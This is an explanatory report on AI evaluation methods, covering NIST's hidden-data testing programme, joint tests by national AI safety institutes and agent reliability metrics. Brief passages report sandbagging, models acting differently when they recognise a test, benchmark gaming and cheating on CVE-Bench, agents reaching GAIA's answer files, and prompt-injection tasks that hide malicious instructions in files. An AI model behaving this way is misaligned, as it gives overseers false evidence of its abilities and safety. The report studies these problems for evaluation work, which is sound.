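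Studies disagree on how much reasoning about being tested changes a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews one study that found little effect and another that found such reasoning made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. They may disagree partly because recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, a finding cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). The same paper mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (roughly, whether it pursues the aims its developers intend) because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

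A score can also understate a model's ability. The tester may have used a poor prompt, which is why the written protocols discuss elicitation at such length, or the model may have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. A tester can't distinguish either of these from a real lack of ability by the score alone. This matters most in tests for dangerous capabilities, where the tester can't rely on anyone to point out that a score is too low.

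### How NIST's hidden tests work

On 27 July 2026, NIST (2026) announced its hidden-data programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). The method is older than language models. NIST has long tested face recognition software by running developers' programs on images it doesn't release. In 2019 it tested software that detects activities in video the same way. Participants submitted a working program, which NIST ran on its own hardware against hidden footage, and NIST posted the results on a public leaderboard.

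AITE has two kinds of participant. A data provider, which might be a hospital or a laboratory, gives NIST a dataset that nobody else can obtain and a task to perform on it. In return, it learns how leading models perform on its data. A model provider submits a model for testing. NIST tests models in order of arrival, as capacity allows, and scores all models on a given task with the same metric. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* states that the agency protects both data and models as controlled unclassified information, the US government's category for sensitive material that is not secret.

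NIST then publishes the scores on a leaderboard with measures of uncertainty. NIST's *AITE Overview* promises results for all submitted systems, along with the names of the organisations that submitted them. This is a useful defence against selective publication, since readers could see all ten scores if a company entered ten versions. (The road map promises results only for each "eligible" model, without defining the word, so there may be exceptions.)

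In the road map, NIST (2026) divides the programme into four phases:

1. NIST accepts a very limited number of additional tests and models, to practise working with outside participants.
2. It accepts a small number, and widens the range of tasks and evaluation techniques.
3. It accepts a large number, and concentrates on scaling up.
4. It keeps adding tests and models over the long term as needs change.

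The phases have no dates, because their timing depends on capacity and interest. NIST began with three tasks and results from one model, and eventually wants hundreds of tasks, datasets or domains.

### What one of the tasks measures

The public safety task tests whether a model can spot emergencies on camera. NIST's *Public Safety Visual Event Recognition* (2026) specifies 3,000 sets of three still images, taken from scripted videos mostly filmed at a distance. The model gets the same prompt with each set and judges, yes or no, whether the images show evidence of a public safety event. NIST compares the model's answers with those of people who watched the videos.

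If there is an event, the three images show its beginning, middle and end. Someone has already found the event and picked out the relevant moments, which is much of the work of monitoring a camera. The task measures whether a model can recognise a staged event from well-chosen images. NIST describes this as a basic ability and plans to add harder tasks.

The scoring formula is also unusual. NIST assumes that 1% of cases involve an event and that a false alarm costs 20 times as much as a miss. It adds up the expected costs and divides them by the cost of always answering no, which gives:

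score = miss rate + 1,980 × false alarm rate

The score is the miss rate plus 1,980 (20 × 0.99/0.01) times the false-alarm rate. A perfect system scores 0, and one that always answers no scores 1. Suppose one system misses 7% of events and never raises a false alarm, while another catches every event but raises a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 cases without an event. They score 0.07 and 1.98, so by this measure the second system is worse than one that always answers no.

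That seems the wrong way round for emergencies. A false alarm makes a dispatcher look at some images unnecessarily, whereas NIST warns in its introduction that people can die if the response is slow. If NIST had set the cost of a miss at 20 times the cost of a false alarm, the multiplier would be 4.95, and the system that catches everything would win by 0.005 to 0.07. NIST may have a good reason, such as a control room with thousands of cameras, but it doesn't give one in the specification. A buyer with different priorities would need both error rates, but the leaderboard shows only the combined score.

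### The first results

NIST's *AITE Test Results* still listed only one entry in mid-August 2026, a model identified only as "Example Model 1", and NIST appears to have announced no further results by early December. The model is open source and dates from autumn 2025, so its scores do not show what current models can do.

The other two tasks also use images. In NIST's *Quantum Dot Control* (2026), the model receives measurements from a tiny semiconductor device that traps electrons, and outputs the probabilities that they show no dot, one dot or two. The score is the mean squared error of those probabilities. In NIST's *Human Genome Variant Curation* (2026), the model receives an image of DNA sequencing data and predicts whether a list of genetic variants is entirely correct. The score is the average of its rates of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting a list.

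Lower scores are better on all three tasks. The last column gives the score, calculated from NIST's formulas, of a system that ignores the images.

| Task | Test items | Example model's score (95% interval) | Score without using the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dot control | 641 | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) | 0.22 or less |
| Human genome variant curation | 10,000 | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) | 0.50 |
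| Public safety event recognition | 3,000 | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) | 1 |

On two of the three tasks, the example model did worse than a system that ignores the images. On quantum dots, a system could score 0.22 or better by always giving each possibility a probability of one third. The model's 0.27 doesn't necessarily mean it can't read the images, because squared error penalises overconfidence. If the correct labels are clear-cut, a model that gives every answer with complete certainty and is right 60% of the time would also score about 0.27.

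The genome result is odder. Always giving the same answer would score 0.5, and reversing all of the model's answers would have scored 0.44. With 10,000 test items, the result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The difficult genome regions that NIST selected may contain patterns that mislead the model, or there may be a mistake in the prompt or the answer key.

The model looks very good on public safety, but the interval is much too narrow as a guide to new cases. A single false alarm would have added at least 0.66 to the score (1,980 divided by at most 3,000). So if NIST applied its published formula, the model raised no false alarms and missed about 7% of the events. NIST calculates the interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the model's test results and measuring how much the score varies. Samples drawn from results without a false alarm can't contain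 one, so the interval reflects only the misses. Even with no false alarms in 3,000 cases, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.1%, which alone would add about 2 to the score.

### The limits of hidden data

Hidden test data prevents memorisation as long as it stays hidden. NIST assembled the three datasets in April 2026, after the example model's release, so the model can't have trained on these test items. New tests still become too easy. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra both beat the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test to date.

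Hiding the items also does not make them representative. The genome items come from difficult regions, and the public safety videos are scripted. NIST warns that people should not expect similar performance on new data and tasks, and says that some generalisation might become possible once AITE has many more of both. For now, the best way for an organisation to get a representative test is to provide the data. If the county supplied questions from its own applicants, with the personal details removed, it could learn how leading models handle its work without running a test itself. NIST would have to accept the dataset, though, and in the early phases it chooses datasets partly for how easily they fit into AITE. The vendor would also have to submit the chatbot, not just the language model underneath.

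An unseen question can still look like a test question. *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, by LatchBio, a company that tests models on biology tasks, reports that the model kept referring to a "grader" in its reasoning, even on tasks that had none. Its results on the biology tasks were close to those of Opus 4.6, although its scores on coding benchmarks were at the level of stronger models. That gap may have several causes, and one possibility is that the model is better at coding than at biology. Hiding the questions doesn't protect the scoring program either. NIST's centre found the most cheating on a version of CVE-Bench that was partly private.

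Secrecy has a cost of its own, which is that outsiders can't check the test. Auditors found the faulty answer keys in public benchmarks by reading the questions. Schaeffer and colleagues found a different kind of error in a widely used open-source scoring program, which had accepted only about 70% of MATH's own official solutions as correct. They could discover this because both the program and the benchmark were public. Nobody outside NIST can do the same for the genome task and find out why a model scored worse than guessing. NIST says that experts confirmed the labels and made spot checks, but it could also let an independent group inspect the items in confidence, or publish old items once it has replaced them. (Secrecy can extend to the testing methods too: according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration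 withheld key documents about its voluntary testing framework.)

Hidden tests are also harder to run on closed models, which developers keep on their own servers. Participants handed over the 2019 video software, so NIST could run it on its own hardware. If a developer won't hand over its model, the tester has to send the questions to the developer's servers, where they are no longer fully hidden. NIST accepts any model that works with AITE's software interface and meets its evaluation criteria, but its overview and road map don't specify where a closed model would run.

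The same difficulty affects DualChem, a benchmark that the company Scale AI developed with NIST's testing centre. Its 600 questions cover chemistry knowledge that people could use for good or harm. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, says that it was key to use questions that models had never seen and to keep the data held out. Scale has already tested about 30 leading models, which typically answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%. Scale had to send the questions to the developers of closed models unless they supplied copies of those models. If those developers kept the questions, a later rise in their models' scores won't be good evidence of progress.

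Privacy software may help. In April 2026 NIST's centre signed a research agreement with OpenMined, which develops such software, according to AgentScout's *NIST CAISI Partners with OpenMined for Secure AI Evaluation Methods* (2026). They want to let evaluators examine a model without seeing its proprietary algorithms or training data. That would protect the developer's secrets, but a hidden test also has to keep the tester's questions from the developer.

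## The same test run by several national institutes

When only NIST runs a hidden test, readers can't tell how much the result depends on NIST's setup. Measurement scientists deal with this by comparing laboratories. An organiser sends identical samples of, say, drinking water to several laboratories with the same written method, and each reports the lead content before seeing the others' figures. If the figures agree, the method works when different laboratories use it. If they don't, the instructions probably leave out something important, or a laboratory didn't follow them.

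Suppose three laboratories each run the benefits benchmark ten times on the same chatbot. Within each laboratory the scores have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, but the three averages are 88%, 91% and 94%. A county that reads only the first laboratory's report sees a score of 88% and very little variation between runs. It can't tell from the report that another laboratory would have reported 94%, and a hundred more runs at the first laboratory wouldn't reveal this.

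The international network of government institutes has published three joint testing exercises, all under its old name. In all three, the institutes were mainly studying how to test models rather than how good the models were. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, looked for a later exercise and had found none by October 2026.

### Three institutes and one model, November 2024

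The pilot is the closest to a classical comparison. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes all ran the open model Llama-3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each institute showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, but the model scored 96.4% in the American test and 89.9% in the Singaporean one.

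The teams then shared their code and read the transcripts together. They found that their programs extracted the final answer differently and cut off the model's reasoning at different lengths. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, compared with 96.4% for the United States and 94.8% for Britain. The original gap was more than ten times the American and British margins of error, which were 0.5 and 0.6 points.

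The scores from before the repair better indicate how much laboratories differ. When teams compare results and debug until their scores converge, the agreement shows that they found the cause of the differences, but not that three new teams would agree on their first attempt. The model also solved nearly every problem, which left little room for scores to differ.

On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the teams deliberately varied their prompts. Britain and Singapore gave basic instructions, and Singapore added four examples. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its prompt. The scores, which combine precision and recall, were 73.3 for Britain, 77.5 for Singapore and 82.7 for the United States. The conflict between using the same prompt and using the best one arises again here, with scores for one model differing by more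 than 9 points.

### Ten languages, February 2025

The second exercise divided the work differently, with Singapore running the main tests in all ten languages and the other institutes mostly translating prompts and marking the answers (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The models were Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), but the results identify them only as A and B. Up to 699 prompts per language covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to override the model's instructions. On average, human reviewers found 85.1% of A's answers and 73.7% of B's acceptable. Results tended to be slightly worse in other languages than in English.

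A third model acted as judge. Its verdicts differed from the human ones more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, and most often in Japanese (18.9%). Japan's institute broke down part of its results, which shows what such a percentage can hide. It had 400 answers from each model on one of the three sets of prompts:

| | Unacceptable answers, by human count | Of these, caught by the judge | Acceptable, by human count | Acceptable, by the judge's count |
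|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 81 | 41 | 79.8% | 89.8% |
| Model 2 | 30 | 11 | 92.5% | 97.3% |

The judge never rejected an answer that the reviewers accepted, but it missed about half of Model 1's bad answers and nearly two-thirds of Model 2's. It also reduced the measured difference between the two models from nearly 13 points to 7.5.

The human marks aren't a perfect reference either. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds when they looked again. Japan's reviewers could see the judge's verdict as they worked, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. The true disagreement between the judge and those reviewers could therefore be larger than measured.

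For the cybersecurity part, Britain ran all the tests with its own software, Inspect. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that the common format saved time because nobody had to reconcile different set-ups afterwards. That is a sensible way to share work, but it removes the differences that a comparison of laboratories is meant to measure.

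### Agents, fraud and private data, July 2025

The third exercise tested agents, and the network published it to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Nine members took part, but the United States did not. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on cybersecurity.

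The first strand used the same 156 tasks in each of nine languages, or 1,404 in total, according to the full report, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives the total as about 1,500. Two agents, A and B, each attempted every task once in each language, using simulated tools.

There were three kinds of task. Some asked the agent outright to do harm, and it passed only if it refused. Others were harmless requests, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a malicious instruction. The rest were harmless requests that an agent could easily handle unsafely, for example by sending a document to the wrong one of two people with the same name.

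Agent A's pass rate ranged from about 33% to 57% depending on the language, with an average of 46%. Agent B's ranged from about 14% to 35%, with an average of 23%. With 156 tasks and one attempt at each, the 95% margin of error for A in a single language is roughly 8 points either way. A's 57% is also the highest result from nine languages, so luck has probably raised it a little.

Canada's chapter gives A's English pass rate as 57.1%, while France's gives 60% for the same run. The two institutes may have treated unscorable tasks differently.

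UK AISI contrasts these results with a top pass rate of about 99% in the earlier conversational exercise. That 99% was the best result for a particular model and type of risk. The comparable figure for agents is 60% to 70%, rather than the 57% and 35% for whole languages. The averages were also lower for the agents (46% and 23%) than for the chat models (85% and 74%). But the models, tasks and scoring rules all changed between the exercises. An agent could also fail a harmless task because it couldn't work the tools, and about 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended in execution failures. The gap therefore suggests that agents are harder to make safe, but doesn't show by how much.

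Two judge models, C and D, disagreed with the human annotators in about 23% and 28% of cases. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Both judges were mostly too lenient. They sometimes passed an agent that had begun a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, which the annotators counted as partial compliance. But in Mandarin, both were stricter than the annotators. France's team noticed that the judges' instructions required them to determine whether each request was malicious, which the testers already knew, and wrote a version without that step.

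Testers can correct for a judge's errors if people mark a random sample of the same answers. They subtract the judge's average error in the sample from the overall score it gave. For Japan's Model 1, a sample of 100 answers would typically show that the judge was 10 points too generous, lowering the model's score from 89.8% to about 80%. The correction would have a standard error of 3 points. The software package in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) supports this kind of correction and does not report results based on fewer than 15 human labels. Fifteen is a bare minimum, since it would give a standard error of nearly 8 points in this example. Testers also cannot reuse a correction for another system or language. The correction for Model 2, for example, would have been about 5 points.

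### Settings that move a cybersecurity score

In the other strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models, E and F, on Cybench (40 tasks) and Intercode (79 tasks). They started from the same baseline of ten attempts per task, a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). Each institute then changed different settings, one at a time.

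| What changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | By far the largest effect: success around 10% on Cybench and around 60% on Intercode |
| Temperature | Higher values hurt one model and made little difference to the other |
| Token limit, from 2.5 to 5 million | Almost no additional successes |
| Number of attempts | Uncertainty fell over the first five, then levelled off |
| Wording of the agent's prompt | No significant effect overall |
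| Removal of one tool | No significant effect overall, but the agents used far more tokens |

To separate these effects, the institutes used HiBayES, the British institute's Bayesian tool. They tried several statistical models and kept the one that fitted best. In outline, it was:

log-odds of success = task + AI model + temperature + (AI model × temperature) + tools + prompt + tokens

The term in brackets lets temperature affect E and F differently. The tasks are grouped by benchmark, and each task's estimate also uses data from the other tasks in its group, which makes estimates based on only ten attempts more stable.

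"No significant effect" does not rule out an effect large enough to matter. On Intercode, E's average success fell from 67.5% to 62.0% with one alternative prompt, and F's fell from 56.5% to 50.8% with the other. A buyer would care about drops of that size, but the experiment was too small to distinguish them from noise.

The token result is more useful. Doubling the token limit on Cybench hardly helped E, even though it had run out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts, because it was mostly repeating itself. F had no Cybench results at the higher limit. More capable agents might well use the extra tokens better, so Seah and colleagues recommend checking, for each test, where additional tokens stop helping.

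The published accounts disagree about whether E or F got worse as the temperature rose. The detailed analysis says it was E, whose average Intercode score fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest settings. The report's summary and UK AISI's web page say it was F. The analysis is probably right, since it includes the measurements. It also notes that only F was running with extra limits on its random choice of words. The same temperature therefore didn't mean the same randomness, and a protocol that specified only the temperature would not have captured this difference.

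Faults in the test environment also affected the scores. According to the summary, the agents met such bugs in 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The two ends of that range are the Intercode figures for E (13% of failed attempts) and F (40%), which come from searching the transcripts for phrases such as "Timeout". A match doesn't prove that the bug caused the failure, but in some cases it clearly did. One task named a file that didn't exist, which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. Laboratories that used the same faulty task would probably all get similarly low scores, so agreement between laboratories can't show that a test is sound.

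### A translated test may be a different test

Both multilingual exercises compared scores across languages even though the questions often weren't equivalent. One prompt in the second exercise tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poetry. Canada's institute marked the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, under which that copyright had expired in 2016, so helping would not have been infringement.

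Agents pose a further problem because their tools must be translated too. If a translator changes a customer's name in the task but not in the simulated database, the agent can't find the customer. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that such mismatches broke some tools and that they could not test every translated function.

Weak language skills can look like safety. In Farsi, the agents resisted malicious instructions hidden in files better than in English. Canada's team concluded that this was because the agents were less able to carry out the instructions, and expects them to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves. A model may also switch languages, as when one of the two chat models answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English.

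The marking was also inconsistent. In the second exercise, the judge accepted a ballad about a gunslinger called Caleb who defends his town with illegal ammunition, but rejected the Farsi version, in which he had an Afghan name, for endorsing illegal weapons. French and English annotators also reached different verdicts on similar answers. Vij and colleagues nevertheless attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote.

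If the county translates its benefits test and the chatbot scores 95% in English and 75% in Spanish, the gap could come from the chatbot, the translation or the marking. Bilingual caseworkers could narrow down the cause by checking that each pair of questions has the same correct answer, then marking a sample of answers in both languages. The county could also write some questions in Spanish first, because a test translated entirely from English covers only what English speakers thought to ask.

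### The spread nobody has published

None of the three exercises produced a figure for how much results vary between laboratories following the same protocol. In the pilot, the teams used different protocols until they had seen one another's results. In the second exercise, Japan and Australia reran the tests in Japanese and Mandarin with Singapore's settings. They used slightly different computing set-ups to see whether this affected the results, but the main findings don't include the size of any change in scores.

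The long list of participants can overstate how many institutes ran the tests. Adan and colleagues found from the published records that only Singapore and Britain ran models in all three exercises, while Canada and Kenya have no documented runs in any. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, and Singapore ran them. The records may be incomplete, and they don't show whether Canada and Kenya wanted a different role. Nine members are named on the fraud and leakage results, but the headline pass rates come from a single run by one laboratory.

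The cybersecurity strand came closer, with three institutes and a shared baseline. But the HiBayES analysis has no term for the laboratory. If Australia's computers had been slower and caused more timeouts, the effect could have appeared to come from whichever settings Australia varied. The term would be easy to add if at least two institutes had run the same settings. If all three ran the baseline, they could publish their separate scores. Three laboratories are too few for a precise estimate of the spread, but with even a rough one, a county could judge whether to worry about a 3-point difference between two institutes' reports.

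## Repeated and disturbed runs: measuring reliability

Even if every laboratory reports the same score, that score is an average, but an applicant for benefits needs the chatbot to get one particular case right every time it comes up.

On the 100-question benefits test, one chatbot always solves half the questions and solves each of the others with probability 0.4. A rival solves each question with probability 0.7. Both have an expected score of 0.70. But if five families in the same circumstances ask the same question, the probability that the first chatbot answers all five correctly, averaged across the questions, is 0.505 (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4⁵), compared with 0.168 (0.7⁵) for the rival.

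Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. Pass@k, the chance that at least one succeeds, suits a programmer who can discard bad attempts, but not a benefits office, where every attempt handles someone's application.

Real agents show the same gap. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent based on the model Sonnet attempted 87 tasks five times each. It completed 24 at least once, but only 12 every time. The agent may be unreliable on some of those 12 too, since an agent with a 90% chance of completing a task has a 59% chance of completing it five times in a row.

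An agent's overall score can barely change between runs even when the agent is unreliable on individual tasks. *AgentLens* (2026), a test for coding agents, ran the same agent five times. The agent's total score averaged 67.3 out of 100 with a standard deviation of only 0.9, but in 16 of the 32 test scenarios it passed on some runs and failed on others.

### Twelve metrics

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt to measure reliability. It divides reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics, each running from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

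| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on repeated runs; similar mix of actions; similar order of actions; similar cost and time |
| Robustness | Performance when tools fail, when data formats change, and when users reword the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration (stated confidence matches the success rate); discrimination (confidence is higher on tasks that succeed); Brier score (both together) |
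| Safety | Compliance (share of tasks without a broken rule); harm severity |

For outcome consistency, testers run each task several times and find p, the share of runs that succeed:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. With the true success probabilities, the first chatbot scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.52, and its rival scores 0.16. With only five runs, the observed success rates vary by chance around the true ones, which raises the expected scores to about 0.62 and 0.33. Scores based on different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable.

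According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the formula in the first draft of the paper gave 0 to every task on which the runs disagreed at all. The current formula replaced it after four readers pointed out the mistake.

Prompt robustness is a ratio, capped at 1:

prompt robustness = accuracy with reworded instructions / accuracy with the original instructions

If rewording the questions lowers a chatbot's accuracy from 70% to 63%, it scores 0.9, the new accuracy divided by the old. This ratio misses fragility when gains and losses cancel out. A chatbot that fails 20 questions it used to solve and solves 20 it used to fail would still score 1.

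To measure calibration, testers ask the agent how confident it is in each result and group the results by confidence:

calibration = 1 − sum over groups of (group's share of results × gap between average confidence and accuracy)

If a chatbot is 90% confident of every answer and gets 70% right, the gap is 0.2 and its calibration is 0.8.

Harm severity covers only the tasks on which the agent broke a rule. A judge model rates the worst violation in each as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1):

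harm severity = 1 − average rating

The name is confusing because a high score means mild harm. The overall safety score is 1 minus the share of tasks with a violation multiplied by the average rating.

Rabanser and colleagues average the first three dimensions into one reliability score but leave safety out, because an average can hide rare disasters. A chatbot that does serious harm in 1% of cases has a safety score of 0.99, so if safety counted for a quarter of the total, that harm would lower the total by only 0.0025. The safety score can also hide rare disasters, though to a lesser degree, since a chatbot that commits a minor violation in 4% of cases also gets 0.99.

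### What happened to 15 agents

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier reviewers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times, which made 825 runs per agent on GAIA and 130 on τ-bench. They set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, so the measured consistency may be higher than users would get.

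The researchers then changed the test conditions. They had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. In other runs, they simulated faults such as timeouts in a fifth of the tool calls, or renamed data fields and changed date formats. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

Outcome consistency was low, ranging from 0.55 to 0.87 on the tracker. Agents tended to choose similar actions on each run but take them in a different order. Larger models were often no more consistent than small ones, and sometimes less so, perhaps because they have more ways to solve a task.

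The agents coped well with timeouts and changed formats, but rewording the instructions made many of them perform worse, especially on GAIA. In τ-bench an agent has few valid actions, which limits the damage from a misunderstanding. On the open web, a slightly different reading can lead it to run a different search.

Calibration improved in recent models, most clearly in Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA. On the tracker it ranges from 0.54 to 0.75, where 0.5 is no better than chance. A chatbot's confidence scores might therefore match its overall accuracy of 80% without showing which 20% of cases to send to a caseworker.

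Newer models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but nine of the 15 agents on the tracker score below 0.5 for harm severity, which is possible only if the judge rated some of their violations as high severity.

Errors in an answer key distort calibration in particular. If a chatbot gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 90 are right, its calibration is perfect. But if the key is wrong for 15 of those 90, the chatbot's official accuracy is 75%, its calibration drops to 0.85, and it looks overconfident. Outcome consistency may not change, because a question that the chatbot gets right five times out of five is marked wrong all five times, and (2p − 1)² is 1 either way. The researchers found this pattern when they compared the full set of airline tasks with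 the 26 clean ones. Calibration improved most on the clean tasks, while consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. The researchers passed the warning on to NIST in the Princeton University comment.

The researchers also found that agents could access GAIA's answers, because the answer to each task was in a file the agent could reach and copies of the benchmark were online. The researchers closed these loopholes before producing the final results.

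### Whether reliability has lagged behind accuracy

The paper's main claim is that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months in which accuracy rose rapidly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where Princeton University found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors.

Accuracy and reliability are scored on scales that work differently, which affects how they compare. Across the tracker's 15 agents, accuracy runs from 17% to 80%, while the reliability score runs only from 0.69 to 0.87. But robustness makes up a third of the reliability score, and 12 of the agents already score above 0.9 on it, so it has little room to rise. If we instead measure each agent's gap from a perfect score, the smallest accuracy gap is 76% smaller than the largest, and the smallest reliability gap is 58% smaller than the largest. Reliability still lags,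 but by less than the raw figures suggest. More accurate agents also tend to be more reliable, with a correlation of 0.92 between the two scores.

An agent can lose points on outcome consistency by improving. If it goes from never completing a task to completing it half the time, its consistency score on that task falls from 1 to 0. The least accurate agent on the tracker has the fifth-best outcome consistency, 0.80, presumably because it consistently fails. One would therefore expect flat consistency scores while agents are learning to do harder tasks.

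The τ-bench results are also imprecise. With 26 tasks, a 70% score has a standard error of 4 to 9 percentage points as an estimate of performance on the wider population of tasks, depending on how much the tasks differ in difficulty.

The study gives good evidence that higher accuracy doesn't automatically make an agent consistent, but weaker evidence about how fast overall reliability is improving. Three of its researchers, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, discuss the trend in *New Paper*, an essay about an earlier draft. They point out that a straight-line projection would bring agents to perfect reliability in three years, but they don't believe it because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

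### Easy questions, sixteen times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests the reliability of newer models in a different way, using 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change the names, the order of the clauses or details of the picture. Eighteen models answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to estimate how often a model would get a whole family right on four attempts at each question, or 16 correct answers out of 16.

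| Model | Correct on a single attempt | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models got 96% to 98% right on single attempts and averaged 86% on the stricter measure.

Some of that drop is simple arithmetic. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were scattered at random, it would get all 16 right only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It does much better because it nearly always fails the same 2% or so of the questions and nearly always solves the rest, so it resembles the first benefits chatbot more than the rival. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six runs, and the other half from questions that it sometimes got right.

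Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the underlying ability, because the models succeeded on at least one attempt in nearly every family. But solving one question in a family doesn't show that a model can solve the other three. If it fails a question on all six attempts, lack of ability is the more natural explanation.

The researchers kept only questions that at least one model in a trial group had got wrong, so the scores don't estimate how often models fail at everyday tasks. The scores also don't show that people are more reliable. People working without tools got 90.8% of the original questions right on a single attempt, but nobody tested them on all 16. If their errors were independent, they would get all 16 right about 21% of the time.

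This test gives a different impression of progress. From Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2, accuracy on single attempts rose by 8 percentage points, while the 16-out-of-16 score rose by 24. The stricter score also reflects accuracy, and when errors are already few, removing some of them raises it a lot. Reliability can therefore appear to improve more slowly or more quickly than accuracy, depending on how it is defined.

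When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its 16-out-of-16 score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on questions about images. Misread images accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. A county whose applicants send photographs of their payslips should test performance on those photographs separately.

### Rare failures, and the comparison with aircraft and reactors

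Rabanser and colleagues took their four dimensions from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failure can kill people. Engineers in those fields usually make a narrower claim about the probability that a system will work without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Pan, Hong and Xie say in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) that such a claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and documented evidence.

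This approach works well for a reactor's safety system. A report from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes how testers fed a digital system a series of simulated inputs, recorded when it sent a trip signal, and used the results to estimate its probability of failing when needed. The approach works much less well for a general-purpose agent. The Princeton researchers acknowledge that there is no fixed list of things users may ask of an agent, and that people can disagree about whether an agent failed if it reached the right result by an unsafe route. They present their metrics as a first step, not a replacement for the engineers' definition.

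The failure rates also differ enormously. Finland's nuclear regulator, STUK, cites a requirement that a reactor's emergency shutdown fail less than once in 100,000 demands. Aviation's target is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

Suppose the county sets a gentler limit and wants to be 95% confident that its chatbot makes a serious mistake in fewer than one in 10,000 cases. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no mistakes in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The county needs that chance to be no more than 5% when p is 0.0001:

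n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 30,000

It would therefore need about 30,000 cases with no serious mistakes, or about 47,000 with one. Existing tests are far smaller. The last two columns show the highest failure rate consistent with a perfect result at 95% confidence.

| Test | Attempts per model | If every attempt counts | If each different task counts once |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, clean tasks | 130 | 2.3% | 11% |
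| GAIA | 825 | 0.36% | 1.8% |
| Humanity's First Exam | 3,264 | 0.09% | 0.55% |

The last column is the safer guide to new cases, because repeating a task gives little evidence about tasks outside the test. None of the models had a perfect result.

Running 30,000 cases through a chatbot is affordable, but marking its answers is harder. If 1% of the answer key were wrong, a perfect chatbot would appear to make 300 mistakes. The evidence can also go out of date before the county has finished collecting it. Pan and colleagues say that after any change to a model, prompt or tool, testers must recheck whatever the change affects, so the county could have to start again when the vendor releases its new model in March.

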